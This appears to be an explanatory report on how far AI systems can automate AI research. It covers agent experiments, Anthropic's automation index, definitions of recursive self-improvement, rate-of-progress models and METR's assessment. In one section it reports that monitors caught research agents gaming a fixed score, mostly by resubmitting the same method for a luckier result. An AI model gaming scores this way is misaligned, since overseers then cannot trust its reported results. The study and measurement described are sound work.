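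The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report instead that they had found no answer. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They published the reviews and most of the records so that others could check their interpretation. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model of the time, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. Both companies have released stronger models since.

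It is also unclear how much frontier development depends on questions like these. If most progress comes from improving scores on known metrics, a model could fail both tests and still do much of the research behind that progress.

### Ten alignment failures and a fixed score

Agents built on the same model did much better when they had a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had them try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and giving in to attempts to bypass safety training. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier results, chose a training method, applied it to the small model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score.

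For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would have an ordinary average of 27% but a geometric mean of zero. By choosing this formula, people had already decided that a method should get no credit unless it improved results on every benchmark.

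On all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

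Chen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, do not treat this as a direct contest. Each researcher submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could keep revising. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and random variation typically moved a score by two points, the highest score would still be about five points too high. Researchers at frontier laboratories might also have had better ideas, given more time and stronger incentives. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of work in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

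Chen and colleagues also tested direction more specifically, starting the agents from a researcher's idea in 30 runs and letting them choose their own starting point in another 30. Performance was similar, which they take as a sign that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But "direction" here means only the first method to try, and the agents could drop the human idea once they had given it a fair trial. The agents could also do without a new human idea partly because they already had many published ones to draw on. Every run began with a survey of published research, and on flattery, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, which built on earlier published work.

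The two studies gave agents very different amounts of direction to set.

| Decision | Two open questions | Ten alignment failures |
|---|---|---|
| Which question to study | People | People |
| Which experiment to run next | The agents | The agents |
| When to stop | The agents, before a deadline | The agents for each method; a time limit or a plateau in scores for the run |
| Which result to trust | The agents, with advice from AI reviewers | A fixed evaluation that people designed |
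| How to divide computing power | The agents, within a budget | People set the same limit for every method |

Neither study tested whether a model can choose a worthwhile question. The studies differed mainly in how agents found out they were wrong. An agent that gets a score every half hour can recover from a poor choice by trying something else. Without a score, it has to recognise the poor choice itself, which the agents on the two open questions failed to do.

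Even a fixed score needs some protection against cheating. Monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in most of these an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Where no good score exists, mistakes may be much harder to catch. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that automated research on such problems could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone.

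In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the corrected version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. People set the goal and the test, so Sonnet 5 directed very little of the research.

### What Anthropic's automation index counts

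In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's six ratings, which Anthropic labels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1, marginal | Looks things up, suggests ideas, polishes text | The work itself, much as before |
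| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large parts of the task | Direct closely, make the decisions and join the parts together |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that most of the rest was at AL3 and none was at AL5.

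At AL4 a person decides what to ask for, so "leads" doesn't mean Claude leads the research. In Mint's account, a system would identify a problem and work out what needs doing about it only at AL5. Anthropic found a similar split between Claude and the users of its coding tool Claude Code, who are not all AI researchers. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

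The index could also be high even if people still made every directional decision. If 6 of 60 equally weighted tasks were directional, AI could lead the other 54, or 90% of the list, while people did all the directional ones.

Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. A model that consistently rated Claude too generously would raise both readings, so the increase is more believable than the exact level. But the increase also depends on how the raters distinguish "collaborates" from "leads". About two-thirds of the work was at AL3 in August, and a slightly looser reading of "high-level request" could move much of it up a level.

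Anthropic plans to update the index regularly. In November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and promised a separate report on how fast the company is progressing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his summary of METR's view that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

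### Fifty experiments, five approvals

Suppose an AI system ranks fifty possible experiments and a person has final approval over the top five. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five experiments from fifty, and the system has reduced them to one. If she can only accept or reject each of the five, she has 32 possible answers.

When a system ranks fifty possible experiments for a researcher, who sets the direction depends on how she uses the list. If she reads all fifty, wrote the ranking criteria and often replaces one of the top five, she is choosing the experiments with the system's help. If she reads a summary of the top five and has approved them every week for three months, the system is choosing the experiments. In either case, she may have chosen the question that all fifty are meant to answer. Who wrote the list also matters, because if the system did, she can't approve an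 experiment it never proposed.

There is some evidence that a recent model could rank such a list well. According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic ran a test in which AI and people chose the next step in research sessions, and Claude's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But picking one step in a session is much easier than deciding whether the project is worth continuing.

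A developer could test how much the person's approval contributes by hiding the model's ranking, letting her choose five of the fifty experiments, and running her five alongside the model's five. If, after several months of repeating this, her experiments were no more useful than the model's, the model would be about as able as she is to choose experiments. Her approval might still prevent harm, but whether it keeps people in control is a separate question from what the model can do.

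A developer who claims that a model "cannot set research direction" therefore has to name the decisions the claim covers. Chen and colleagues' agents could already choose experiments well when they had a quick and trustworthy score. For open questions, the two rejected papers are only weak evidence of inability. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds less than 5% of the time, a developer would need to see it fail 59 independent attempts in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. At $3,000 each, the model use for 59 attempts would cost $177,000. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but would find it harder to get dozens of unpublished papers whose authors are willing to spend days grading the results.

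## Full automation of AI research

Full automation of AI research means that AI systems do every part of the research and need no human contribution. Whether AI systems meet this definition depends on what counts as part of the research and on what "need" means. AI research might still not be fully automated even if a model chose research questions as well as the best scientists, which is the work that researchers expected to keep longest.

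### What "full" can mean

In a hypothetical laboratory, AI systems propose the projects, run the experiments, judge the results and train the next model. Forty people still work there. Ten approve large training runs, because company rules require a human signature. The other thirty replace failed chips, buy electricity and oversee construction of a new data centre.

If the ten approvers add nothing that the models couldn't supply, the models can do all the research even though people are still involved in running the laboratory. Conversely, a company might dismiss its researchers too early, leaving a laboratory that runs without people even though its AI systems do some tasks badly.

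A definition based on ability also needs a cost limit, because a model might complete some tasks only with so many attempts that no company would pay for them. Models that could do all the work at three times the cost of the staff would meet Anthropic's limit of five times the staff's cost, but not Google DeepMind's limit, which is roughly equal to the staff's cost.

The thirty other employees matter only if AI research includes chips and data centres. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for AI systems that do much of the work of finding, testing and implementing successive improvements with limited human direction. Such systems may still rely on infrastructure that people run, but anyone who uses the term has to specify how much people are involved and where.

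How long the improvement could continue depends partly on whether it includes hardware. Systems that improve only software depend on the chips that people supply, and must keep finding better ways to use them. Systems that could also make and install chips could enlarge their own supply, but they would need factories, building sites and power stations as well as a good chip design. A laboratory could therefore automate its software research long before anyone automated the production and installation of chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines recursive improvement broadly, as AI helping with its own research and development. It suggests that the process could become explosive, particularly if systems can improve a wide range of their abilities fully autonomously.

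### The last tasks

If Epoch AI's list of research tasks had exactly 60 entries, an AI system that could do 57 of them (95%) would not have fully automated AI research, and neither would one that could do 59.

Full automation requires AI to be able to do every research task, so a single exception makes it false. Suppose AI research consists of sixty tasks, and a forecaster thinks there is a 95% chance that AI can do any given one, independently of the others. The chance that AI can do all of them is then 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. She can be 95% confident that full automation has not arrived while believing that AI can probably do whichever task a colleague names. The tasks are actually related, because a model that plans one kind of experiment well will probably plan others well, so the chance of full automation would be higher than 5%. Even so, denying full automation is a weak claim, because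 it is true whether AI still can't do one task or fifty.

The list of tasks also changes as AI takes over some of them. Researchers who supervise several agents at once spend time checking the agents' work and deciding which ones should get more computing power, which few researchers did before coding agents existed. A system might do everything on a list from 2020 and still depend on people for this newer work, so a definition that refers to "all" tasks needs to specify the date of its task list.

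A system that gets faster at the tasks it can already do doesn't necessarily get closer to doing the remaining ones. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives a small example in which a program repairs logic circuits written as code. When the program learned from its failed attempts, it needed about 10 checks on average to find the right repair, compared with 1,094 when it tried the candidates in order. But it could solve only the same problems as before. Letting it edit more of the code raised the number of solvable problems from 81 to 2,187. The experiment used simple search procedures and no language model, so it illustrates the distinction but isn't evidence about current AI. A research agent could similarly become a hundred times faster at running experiments and still be unable to choose a worthwhile question.

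### Names for the top of the scale

In September 2026, Chinese researchers proposed a five-level scale in a paper called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale che crea i successori* counts 35 authors, who work at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, among other places. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes the stages:

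- Level 1: the AI system carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed.
- Level 2: it also chooses how to improve itself.
- Levels 3 and 4: it works out what new information or experience it needs, and adapts to changes after its release.
- Level 5: it keeps refining the methods it uses to improve.

An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond a single task and passes to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects one of its answers is not on the scale.

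The levels describe how much of the improvement process a system controls, not how much of the research it does. Agents that choose training methods to raise a fixed score, as in the experiments on alignment failures, would be at about level 2 if they were improving themselves. The paper predicts that progress will vary between fields, with a clearer path in software engineering than in robotics or scientific discovery. So a system could reach level 5 in a narrow area, such as writing faster code, while people did most of the remaining research.

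It is hard to show that a system has reached level 5, because a better final model doesn't prove that the method of improvement got better. Suppose a system raises a model's score from 50 to 60 in its first round and from 60 to 75 in its second. Its methods may have improved, or the better model may have been easier to train further. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) recommends a "swap test", which applies the old and new methods to the same starting model with the same budget and compares the results. The paper examines 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared the earlier and later procedures from the same starting point with the same budget.

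Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, distinguishes only weak and strong recursion in a personal post on Hyperdimensional in November 2026. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, or railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology can autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor. As far as he knows, this has never happened. Even people don't qualify, since they don't design their children's brains to be better than their own.

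Ball's distinction separates ordinary technological progress from something new, but it puts very different laboratories in the same category. If AI systems did 95% of the work on their successors and people drew up the plan, that would still be weak recursion, like the railways. Ball acknowledges that weak recursion can be powerful, and thinks it could make AI capabilities grow faster over the next year or so than ever before.

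The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines a milestone short of full automation called the "automated coder", which could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. Its "superhuman AI researcher" could replace the human researchers too. If people choose a laboratory's projects and AI systems do everything else, the laboratory has an automated coder, but it has a superhuman AI researcher only if the systems could also have chosen the projects at least as well as the people did.

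### Where systems stood in late 2026

AI had not yet met any of these definitions in November 2026, except perhaps that of the automated coder. In its study of Anthropic, the best-informed outside assessment, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR also estimated that the company's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR was told that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions mattered less. METR also saw "some signs" that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

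METR interviewed about 15 staff members and had access to internal documents on autonomous research. The Indian Express reports that its evidence covered unreleased models, the latest of which finished training in September or October, so the finding is more current than most tests of public models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how close the models came or which contributions METR considered most important. The finding also doesn't rule out that the models made many smaller contributions alone.

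According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents now run complete research workflows, from generating an idea to writing the paper, but it remains unclear how well self-improving systems can make frontier research more efficient. An agent can complete every step of a workflow without fully automating research, because the resulting paper may be wrong or unimportant. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) observes that automated researchers produce fluent papers whose claims are hard to check.

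Der Spiegel (2026) quotes a researcher named Yang who proposes a test for a truly self-learning system. Such a system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence, and would break that goal into smaller tasks itself. Yang says that today's models can't do this and that people still decide which part of the code AI should improve.

Ball makes a related argument about METR's study. He asks who specified the "well-specified tasks" on which Anthropic's models were improving so quickly, and suspects that human researchers often did, working towards objectives set by managers. He therefore sees "almost no evidence" of strong recursion at Anthropic or OpenAI. If he is right, the fact that humans often set the tasks is good evidence about how the companies work but weaker evidence about what their models can do.

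### Forecasts and their objects

OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment". A model could contribute to such progress while people still made essential contributions, so OpenAI could meet its target without fully automating its research.

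Other forecasts are earlier. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extends the trend in Anthropic's internal data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near full automation plausible by the end of that year. Thezvi writes that a "naive extrapolation" of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit bottlenecks.

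Todd's forecast is based on a steep trend, but that trend tracks work that Claude "leads" under a person's supervision. Even if Claude led 100% of a laboratory's work, people could still be involved in every project. None of the work had reached the fully autonomous level by August, so the published index shows no growth in autonomous work to extrapolate. A forecast of full automation therefore depends on the assumption that the last step will follow soon after the earlier ones.

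In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said the world might be "a couple of months away" from AI that matches the best humans at AI research. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Salvaggio (2026) quotes Patel critically in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

Salvaggio objects that recent gains are largest where a program can check the answer, and that they don't show progress in the other abilities self-improvement needs. He also doubts that many copies of one model would generate enough variety, because copies with the same training tend to converge on the same ideas. Without new input, a closed loop could amplify its own errors. The agents in the alignment experiments did converge when they tried to reduce flattery, but they still beat the best human ideas. Lack of variety may therefore slow research on open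 questions without preventing gains on measurable ones.

The computer scientist Peter Bentley told Live Science that the idea of AI generating better and better AIs by itself is "nonsense". He says such a system would also have to improve its own hardware, which matters only if full automation includes the supply chain. He also says it would need exhaustive real-world testing. That requirement applies to software research too, because some failures appear only after a model has been in use for a while, and faster research doesn't shorten that wait.

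*The Last AI Built by Humans* gives no timetable. It says that self-improving systems may need enormous computing power, and human supervision to make sure that each round brings a real gain. If developing and testing a successor costs more than the improvement is worth, the approach has no practical advantage. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that the paper describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans. Forecasters could then disagree about whether full automation had arrived even if they had all the facts. If Claude led nearly all of Anthropic's research at the end of 2027 while people still set the goals and approved each training run, Todd could reasonably say that his forecast had come true, and Ball could reasonably say that strong recursion had not begun.

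## How partial automation changes a lab's rate of progress

AI can speed up a lab's progress long before it does all of the lab's research. But the rate at which the lab's models improve usually rises much less than the pace of its researchers' work, because research also needs chips for experiments and some progress comes from training on more chips.

### From faster work to faster models

Suppose AI makes 80% of a laboratory's research work go ten times as fast, while people do the other 20% at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 28, made up of 20 hours at the old speed and 8 hours for the rest. The laboratory gets through projects about 3.6 times as fast (100/28). In general, if AI speeds up a share *s* of the labour by a factor of *k*, the labour uplift *U* is

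*U* = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If AI did 80% of a 100-hour project instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so the uplift could never exceed 5. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the same effect limits what a computer gains from extra processors.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Economists often combine two inputs with a Cobb–Douglas function, which raises each input to a power that reflects its importance and multiplies the results. If labour and experiments matter equally, both powers are one half. The speed of software progress relative to its old speed, *p*, is then

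*p* = √(*U* × *E*)

where *E* is the computing power for experiments, relative to what the laboratory would have had without AI. If AI leaves the supply of chips unchanged, *E* is 1 and software progress is about 1.9 times as fast (√3.6).

Laboratories also improve their models by training them on more chips each year. If software normally accounts for a share *w* of progress, and training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, the rate multiplier *m* is

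*m* = *w* × *p* + (1 − *w*)

If software accounts for half of progress, the laboratory's models improve about 1.4 times as fast as before. Anthropic gives the example of a laboratory whose effective scale normally grows ninefold a year. At the faster rate, its scale would grow about 24-fold a year, far less than the 81-fold growth that a doubled rate requires.

To double its overall rate of progress, the laboratory would need software progress to be 3 times as fast, because (3 + 1)/2 = 2. That requires a labour uplift of 9, since √9 = 3. Even if AI worked instantly, it would have to do 89% of the original work, leaving one-ninth for people. If AI were only ten times as fast as people, it would have to do nearly 99%.

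Doubling the rate of progress therefore requires far more than assistance but less than full automation. If planning took 10% of researchers' time and AI did everything else almost instantly, the lab could double its rate while people still chose every research question.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes a similar calculation, starting from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. Cotra estimates that this would require software progress to be 2.5–3 times as fast, and widens the range to 2–3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain. Squaring that gives a labour uplift of 4–9. She compares an uplift of ten to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. She argues that hiring would not have the same effect, because a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much valuable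 work done as one person.

The result depends only slightly on software's share of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that each year training compute grows four- to fivefold and algorithms become 3 to 10 times as efficient. The following table assumes that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and shows what doubling the overall rate of progress would require.

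| Normal yearly gain in software efficiency | Software's share of progress | Software speed-up needed | Labour uplift needed | Share of work AI must do, if it works instantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 42% | 3.4 | 11 | 91% |
| 4.5 times | 50% | 3.0 | 9 | 89% |
| 10 times | 60% | 2.7 | 7 | 86% |

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) estimates that AI would probably need to be able to automate more than 75% of research tasks to triple the pace of software progress, which is Davidson's proposed threshold.

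### When people move to the remaining work

Amdahl's law gives the right uplift only if people move to the work that AI can't do. Suppose 80 of a laboratory's 100 researchers write and run code, while the other 20 choose experiments and interpret the results. If AI takes over the coding and the 80 leave, the remaining 20 still work at their old speed, so the laboratory is no faster. It reaches the fivefold limit given by Amdahl's law only if all 80 can choose and interpret experiments as well as the original 20.

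The law also holds only if the tasks are strict complements, meaning that every project needs them in fixed proportions. Researchers may use more code when it is easy to produce, for example by running ten quick experiments instead of thinking for a day about which one to run.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from Anthropic's figures that coding and other research work are not strict complements. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. If coding used to take half their time and every project needed a fixed amount of it, even instant coding could only have doubled their output, because the other half of the work would still have taken just as long.

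Kwa instead combines code and other work with a Cobb–Douglas function. If coding was half the job, eight times as much code gives a labour uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The estimate falls to 2.3–2.7 if AI speeds up routine code more than important code. It could be lower still if AI writes longer programs for the same purpose, or if researchers now produce a lot of barely useful code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though he says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

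For the laboratory in the original example, the same function gives a labour uplift of 10^0.8, or about 6.3, instead of 3.6. This raises the overall rate multiplier from 1.4 to about 1.8. Amdahl's law therefore gives a cautious estimate if researchers can replace some of their slower work with automated coding.

Kwa estimates that a labour uplift of about 3.5 would double Anthropic's research speed. This is much lower than 9 mainly because he doesn't separate the progress that comes from larger training runs. If those runs account for half of all progress, his figures imply that doubling the overall rate takes an uplift of about 7.

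### The limit that experiments set

Computing power for experiments could limit the speed-up much more than the square root suggests. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that a shortage of chips was already delaying experiments, so a lot of extra labour would not bring an enormous speed-up.

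How tight the limit is depends on how easily labour can substitute for chips, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu measure this with an elasticity of substitution, σ. The square-root formula corresponds to σ = 1. If σ is 0.5, with the two inputs still equally important, the formula becomes

*p* = 2 / (1/*U* + 1/*E*)

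A labour uplift of 3.6 now makes software progress about 1.6 times as fast, and an infinite uplift could at most double it. If software accounted for half of progress, the overall rate multiplier could not exceed 1.5, so AI labour alone could not double the laboratory's rate. Cunningham and colleagues describe Whitfill and Wu's attempt to estimate σ from data as inconclusive.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further and treats computing power for experiments as the only input to better algorithms, partly because this simplifies the forecast. If that were literally true, automating research labour would not speed up progress. METR's conclusion that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is evidence against a limit that strict.

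AI can also change how much computing power is available for experiments. Agents themselves run on chips, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents took a fifth of the chips that would otherwise run experiments, the software speed-up in the original example would fall from 1.9 to 1.7. If instead better code halved the computing power each experiment needed, the laboratory could run twice as many experiments, and software progress would be about 2.7 times as fast. Research engineering assistance can therefore speed up progress both by saving researchers' time and by reducing the computing power their experiments need.

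### How long the faster rate lasts

The speed-ups described so far apply only at the start, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. As a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI research effort, counting both people and chips, and algorithmic efficiency both tripled each year. If those figures are right, a laboratory has to keep tripling its effort each year to keep software progress steady.

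Suppose the laboratory adopts AI tools that initially make software progress 1.9 times as fast, and the tools never improve. After a year, progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before, and it would keep falling towards the old rate. The laboratory would end up about seven months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and would keep that lead.

To keep software progress at twice its old rate, the laboratory has to make its algorithms nine times as efficient each year, so its research effort has to grow ninefold a year too. Hiring and new chips provide threefold growth, and AI has to provide the other factor of three. Because effort rises only with the square root of labour, AI's labour uplift has to grow ninefold a year. A laboratory that began with an uplift of 4 would need about 10 after five months.

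Cotra makes the same kind of adjustment when she raises her estimate from 4–9 to about 10, a figure she calls very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar uplift, roughly twelvefold. But keeping software progress at three times its old rate would require an uplift that starts at 9 and passes 50 within five months, so Cotra's figure is near the low end of that range.

A jump and a faster trend can also occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds both in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores jumped once and then grew two to three times as fast as those of other models. This shows that the two effects can be told apart in a record of progress, but not that automated research caused either.

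An even stronger possibility is that AI keeps speeding up its own improvement without new hires or new chips. The three conditions require different things of AI.

| Condition | What AI must provide | Effect on software progress |
|---|---|---|
| One-off speed-up | A single improvement in researchers' tools | It jumps, then falls back towards the old rate |
| Sustained faster rate | A labour uplift that keeps growing, on top of normal growth in staff and chips | It stays above the old rate |
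| Self-sustaining acceleration | Enough extra research effort to speed up progress by itself | It keeps getting faster even if staff and chips stop growing |

### When the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues work out when acceleration becomes self-sustaining. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort that produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

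*r* × *a* × *b* > 1

Here *r* is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Of the other two factors, *b* is how strongly the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) responds to better algorithms, and *a* is the proportional gain in research effort from each extra ECI point.

They take *r* as 1, because efficiency and effort both tripled each year, and estimate *b* at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The acceleration therefore sustains itself if *a* is above 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive.

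To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave little or no uplift at the start of that period and take the fourfold uplift in Anthropic's survey for the end. Uplift therefore grows by about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At this rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency multiplies research effort by only about 1.5, but effort would have to double to keep up the pace. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

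The 9% average for the period is probably too high, because staff may overestimate their uplift and because labour is only part of research effort. If effort rises with the square root of labour, the gain is closer to 4% per point. But the gain per point may have increased recently. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model put their uplift at twice what they reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model scored less than five points higher, labour uplift grew by more than 15% per point between the two models.

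The 15% threshold is also uncertain. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is that algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year. If that were right and research effort still only tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. The calculation also leaves out a source of feedback, because revenue from better models could pay for more chips. Whitfill and Cunningham (METR, 2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

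Better data from the companies would narrow this uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how researchers spend their time, which would also help estimate the share of labour in Amdahl's law.

An acceleration that sustains itself at first can still stop. If AI speeds up only one of two equally expensive parts of training, the total cost can fall by at most half, however good AI becomes at that part. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They cite a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while the returns to human labour declined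 much less.

Even full automation might not lead to self-sustaining acceleration. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues argue that progress could still slow down if ideas became harder to find or if chips ran short. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* finds, however, that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would put *r* above 1. If so, the first systems to automate AI development fully could produce dramatically better ones within months, even with a fixed supply of chips.

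How fast capabilities could grow also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capabilities could grow faster than exponentially without heading towards infinity at a fixed date. They would head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time per round shrank rapidly towards zero, but training a frontier model now takes weeks or months.

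The initial speed-up from full automation is also uncertain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that software progress would be between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–24, with a median of 8. If software accounts for half of progress, the overall rate multiplier is 4.5 at the median and 1.5 at the low end.

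## METR's measurement of faster progress at Anthropic

Outsiders can rarely estimate a rate multiplier because they lack access to the laboratory's internal records. In 2026 Anthropic opened many of its records to METR, which published its assessment on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main cause. But AI had mostly sped up the work of Anthropic's researchers rather than done research on its own.

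### What METR could see

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates their effort as equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, though not about the most sensitive subjects. According to passages from the report that thezvi quotes, Anthropic also gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code written and records of spending on AI agents. In a few cases it withheld information it considered too sensitive.

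Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models, so it relied largely on data that Anthropic had collected. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic has since given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, under a separate agreement.

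For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The main evidence left in the public version is a record of benchmark scores.

### A steeper line on the index

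METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared the slope before October 2025 with the slope afterwards. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's scores had risen about as much in the past year as in the previous two.

METR's overall judgement, which also took the redacted evidence into account, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also allows for doubts about the index itself. Most of the METR staff on the project accepted the judgement, though they disagreed about some of the evidence. METR had initially thought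 a large acceleration unlikely, because research has diminishing returns and much of Anthropic's progress depends on growth in computing power.

The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to METR, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

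Without the unreleased models, it is hard to tell a faster trend from a single jump. Suppose a laboratory normally gains 15 points a year, and one large model adds another 10 points at once. The laboratory gains 25 points that year, about 1.7 times its usual rate, but goes back to gaining 15 the next year. If its research had become faster, it would keep gaining 25. Thezvi says the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks the scores of the unreleased models rule this out.

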